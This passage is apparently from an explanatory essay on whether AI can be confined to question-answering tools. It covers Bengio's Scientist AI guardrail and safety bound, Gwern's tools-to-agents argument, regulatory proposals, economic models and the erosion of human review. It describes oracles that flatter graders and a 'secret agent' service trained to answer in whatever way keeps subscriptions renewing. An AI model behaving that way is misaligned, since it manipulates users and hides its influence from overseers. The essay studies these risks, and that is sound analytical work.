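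An oracle trained like this could slant its answers wherever the grader's preferences differ from the truth, so restricting a system to answering questions doesn't guarantee neutral answers.

### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training on human approval rewards answers for their effect on the people judging them. They cite language models' tendency to flatter users, which can mean endorsing dangerous beliefs or plans, and propose removing this kind of reward from training. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Their design, called Scientist AI, is built around a Predictor called Q. Given a statement *y* and context *x*, Q estimates the probability of *y*, written Q(*y* | *x*). Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows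 from updating a set of starting beliefs on a fixed dataset.

Most text enters that dataset as a record of a claim, not as fact. If a website states that a herb cures migraine, the software records that the website made this claim on this date, which is true whether or not the herb works. "The herb cures migraine" becomes a separate statement that may or may not be true, and the Predictor must consider it as one possible explanation of the website's claim. Another might be that the site sells the herb. Someone who asks whether the herb works should then get the probability that the separate statement is true, rather than an imitation of what people write. The system likewise treats expressions of ambition or fear as things people said that need explaining. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion has to achieve but have not supplied a finished algorithm.

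They also require training to be *consequence-invariant*, which means developers may never reward or select a version of the Predictor because of what its answers caused. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If developers later observe what happened, they can add it to the data for a new training run as an ordinary observation.

A toy example shows what the formal rule excludes. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the Predictor's forecasts influence it. If the Predictor forecasts a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, that becomes the true probability. An agent could steer the marker to +5 by making a move right more likely below +5 and a move left more likely above it. A Predictor that fully satisfied the rule couldn't do this from every starting point, because it would have to treat mirror-image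 futures alike, and any pull towards +5 would be matched by an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of 0. It could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, so the rule's protection against steering depends on the situation's symmetries.

### The safety bound

Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the paper's main theorem limits the chance of this. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its use would raise the odds of that harm beyond a chosen threshold even behind the guardrail. The theorem states that, at every stage of training,

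probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two quantities, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far they fall short of the training target. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C_bad is the most that training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any group. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds within every group also holds for the average over groups.

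The hard part is showing that both quantities are small. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot that seriously harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. For this to happen, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10 to the power of −20,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The calculation probably doesn't describe real networks well, because their errors often share a cause. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow emotional manipulation, could cause thousands of the errors.

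They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous Predictors. That argument is reasonable, but nobody can yet calculate C_bad or R_shell. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one group would show that R_shell isn't small, but experiments alone couldn't establish that it is. The safety case also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting beliefs, and that a perfectly accurate Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, ordinary errors from missing data, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

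### Would the Predictor be outcompeted?

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues answer an objection much like Gwern's, that competitive AI must run experiments, gather information and adapt, so a system that doesn't act will lose. They reply that people, or a scaffold with explicit, audited rules, can search databases and run other tools, then pass the results to the Predictor as further context. They would even let a learned component choose the tool calls, provided its success is measured by more accurate prediction and not by some effect on the world.

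This answers much of Gwern's argument about information. A scaffold can request data that the Predictor lacks, so the system can get some of the benefit of active learning without a person approving every request. The reply is much weaker on competition, because it gives no evidence that a Predictor with a scaffold would perform as well as a model that learns directly from the results of its own actions. The design forbids training the Predictor this way. If Barak is right, the ban reduces performance only slightly, but the gains that OpenAI and Cursor have made with reinforcement learning suggest that the loss could be large, at least in programming.

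The reply is also a partial concession to Gwern, because once a scaffold chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, the whole system is an agent AI, even if the Predictor inside it only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such agents to later work, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current direction of its research. LawZero also proposes using the Predictor as a guardrail on other developers' agents. In that role it would only have to recognise which of an agent's actions would cause harm, not do the agent's job better than the agent, though with a very capable agent that may be nearly as hard.

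## Can question-answering systems stay confined under economic pressure?

Even if a predictor were as accurate as an agent, its users could switch to the agent because it also does the work. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who credited Gwern's essay as the main inspiration for his views on agency, went further. He predicted that once human-level AI agents are possible, they will beat people working with tools in every important competition, including those for money and power.

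Joe Carlsmith, who quoted Gwern in a 2021 report on AI risk written at Open Philanthropy, was less certain. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build advanced planning systems, assuming they become possible and affordable by 2070. The other 20% mostly reflected the possibility that planning proves less useful than it looks, since people have a poor record of guessing which abilities a task requires. His estimate isn't quite a forecast about confinement, because he would count a system that plans its answers as an agent even if it can only answer questions.

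### Many narrow services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2019 report that general agents would have little to offer the market. He expected a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating documents or designing a circuit. One of those services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up its own improvement without any agent rewriting itself. People could guide that research without approving every step. He thought a single agent that did everything would be riskier and harder to understand, and no more useful.

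A later critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Drexler had left out general-purpose models, which developers train once and then adapt cheaply. In the critic's invented example, automating 100 tasks separately costs $1 trillion each, or $100 trillion in total. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the same tasks cost about $1.1 trillion. The critic granted that specialised models may still be cheaper to run. When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he replied that one general model can provide many bounded services. But he accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought and that someone would probably build them.

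Bounded services also don't guarantee that people will approve what AI does. Carlsmith imagined a company that automates its chief executive's planning with separate systems: one proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together these systems run the company, although none of them has that goal. Drexler could therefore be right that developers will build AI as bounded services even if Gwern is right that people will stop approving its actions.

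### Choosing tools by law

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks governments can override market pressure. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued against a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. If nobody can control AGI, he argued, both countries lose as soon as either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. Each country therefore has a selfish reason to restrain its own companies without waiting for a treaty, just as it already requires safety approval for drugs and aircraft.

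Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. His definition includes self-driving cars, which are agents in Gwern's sense, so he isn't proposing to confine AI to answering questions. Much of what Gwern predicted could happen under Tegmark's rules.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) describes how governments might enforce the choice. The requirements for a system depend on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, has one and would need a safety audit. OpenAI's o3 has two, so regulators would have to approve a numerical limit on its risk of major harm. A system with all three would need a mathematical proof that people can control it, including that it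 will never resist being switched off. The scheme also bans training or using systems above a set amount of computing power until countries agree otherwise.

Under these rules, a developer that let o3 carry out long tasks unsupervised would need a proof where it previously needed a risk estimate. This would put a large burden on the kind of autonomous use that Gwern expects the market to favor.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay objected that a country could regulate consumer products while secretly building AGI for its military. Restraint out of self-interest also works only if leaders already believe that AGI would be uncontrollable. And self-interest of this kind gives a country no reason to forbid weaker agents, such as a programming agent that makes mistakes but earns its owner money. Governments would need ordinary reasons to regulate those agents, such as harm to customers.

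### What society would give up

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, cites both Gwern and Tegmark and estimates how much growth a society would lose by allowing only tools. The model compares two extreme economies:

- **Tools only:** Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)
- **Agents allowed:** Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Y is output, K is physical capital, A is the level of technology and L is the number of human workers. N is the number of AI agents, and each does the work of ω people. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35.

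Suppose an economy has 100 million workers and adds agents that do the work of another 100 million, doubling effective labour. If capital and technology stay fixed, output is multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%. Output grows less than labour because twice as much labour is sharing the same buildings and machines.

Agents also speed up research, which raises A. In the tool economy, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, but the number of researchers still depends on the population. In the agent economy, firms can add researchers by buying computers. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain quantities at random from wide ranges.

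| | No AI | Tools only | Agents allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

The agent economy grew faster than the tool economy by a median of 2.6 percentage points a year. Tools outperformed agents in about 2% of runs, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. On average, the agent economy was about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy by 2045. Runs with explosive growth raised that average considerably; a gap of 2.6 points sustained for 20 years would make the agent economy only about 65% larger. The results depended most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support, and Sytsma's highest value for this is a thousand times the lowest.

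Much of the result follows from the assumptions. Sytsma ties the tool economy to population growth, and tools raise output only by helping researchers. In the model, software that halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract adds nothing directly to output. The agent economy has no accidents because Sytsma assumes that developers have solved safety. Under Tegmark's definition, agents that people can reliably control would count as tools, so the comparison doesn't really test his proposal.

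Even so, Sytsma describes the threshold for preferring tools as relatively modest. A highly risk-averse planner would choose tools if their safety benefits through 2045 were worth about 1.2 times the GDP of 2025, while a planner with little risk aversion would require about 2.8 times. Extending the comparison beyond 2045 raises the range to between 2.4 and 7.7 times.

### Why a rival would defect

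Sytsma's figures describe the gain to a whole society, but a firm decides based on what it can gain over its rivals. The model doesn't estimate this private advantage, which can be large even when society gains nothing. It also leaves out competition between countries.

Suppose two firms each earn $50 million a year and have people review their AI's output. One drops review, works faster and takes $20 million of business from the other, but loses $2 million a year to errors. It now earns $68 million and its rival $30 million. The rival then drops review too, and each firm earns $48 million. That is less than they started with, but a firm that restored review alone would fall to $30 million.

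Conversely, an agent might discover a treatment worth billions to patients but earn its owner little because competitors can copy it. The size of the gain to society therefore doesn't show whether firms will switch from tools to agents. In the example, a law requiring both firms to keep review would leave each of them $2 million better off. No authority can impose such a law between countries, so Tegmark needs leaders to see unrestrained AGI as a danger to themselves.

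### From chatbots to agents

In a 2023 forum discussion, a critic of the argument that tools become agents wrote that language models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that AI risk theorists hadn't predicted this. Gwern answered that in June 2020 people had taken only weeks to connect OpenAI's model to a command line and try to make it autonomous. Since then, developers had given models internet access, and OpenAI had added plugins that let them browse the web and run code. The critic replied that the models still had no drive to change the world and stopped after each answer. That may matter a great deal for how dangerous they are, but Gwern's economic prediction was about what people would do with them, and people did keep turning them into agents.

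Those agents have become much more useful. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The index measures what agents can do when people let them act, and a client can still inspect the finished work before using it.

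Inside AI companies, people remain more involved than this progress might suggest. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It found no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. A month later, its chief called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts conflict on how much AI has sped up the work, but AI could be a major help even while people still steer or contribute to most changes.

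Keeping people involved can also increase the pressure to remove them, as Gwern's calculation about slow reviewers suggested. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues argue in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that tasks that still need people could become economic bottlenecks, giving firms more reason to automate them. Such bottlenecks may already be starting to form in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

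Regulation can slow the removal of human reviewers or set a schedule for it. Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample. The company can't drop review as soon as that becomes profitable, but under the plan most prescriptions will eventually take effect without a physician having read them.

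### Does the person improve the result?

Firms have less reason to keep a reviewer who makes the output worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from that analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55% and the two together 69%. The person must have overruled the AI wrongly more often than rightly.

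*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts that human-AI pairs outperformed the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but did worse by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. If that pattern holds, human review becomes less valuable as AI improves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of which were not in the earlier review. People working with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks, though the analysis can't show that this caused the improvement.

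The shortfall of 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. It also compares the pair with the better partner, which was sometimes the person, so it doesn't show that AI alone usually does best. Average performance is also a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to stop a rare disaster.

Doctors in one trial barely benefited from access to an AI system that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial, in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient.

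### How confinement ends

Confinement can end when the developer adds tools, as OpenAI did with its plugins. One company can thus turn the system into an agent for every customer. This is probably the easiest change to regulate, because few companies build the strongest models and a regulator can see which products can take actions. Requiring a proof of control, as the Future of Life Institute demands, would in effect ban the change until someone could supply one. Liability for harm would be a milder deterrent, since the developer could still add tools if it expected to earn more than it would pay in damages.

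A user can also build the agent without the developer's help, by adding a scaffold like the loop Tallinn described to Karnofsky. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can forbid this in its terms, watch for long automated sequences of questions and close accounts. It loses these controls once it lets people download the model. Cost is also a weak barrier. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if current trends hold, the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall at least fourfold each year. A job that takes a scaffold $1,000 of computing today would then take about $4 or less in four years.

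In a third case, the software doesn't change, but approval becomes a formality. A reviewer who must approve 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Requiring a signature won't help, but a regulator could limit cases per reviewer, or insert known errors and measure how many the reviewer catches. Both make review slower or costlier, so firms are unlikely to adopt them unless their competitors must too. Checking a sample properly, as in the last stage of Utah's pilot, may be better than approving everything carelessly, but it misses rare errors. If 1 prescription in 100 is wrong, a random sample of 20 has only about an 18% chance of including a bad one.

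Training a system on the effects of its answers is the hardest change to see from outside. A health-advice service might only answer questions, while its owner trains it to give whatever answers lead people to renew their subscriptions. The service would then be what Gwern called a secret agent, and limits on autonomy wouldn't help because it only gives answers. Drexler suggested that developers should train advisers on the predicted results of following their advice, and never on whether people accept it, though he conceded that competition may favour appealing messages. The training rule for Scientist AI goes further and forbids any reward based on what an answer caused. A developer that follows either rule gives up a profitable way to improve its product, and a regulator would need access to training records to enforce either one.
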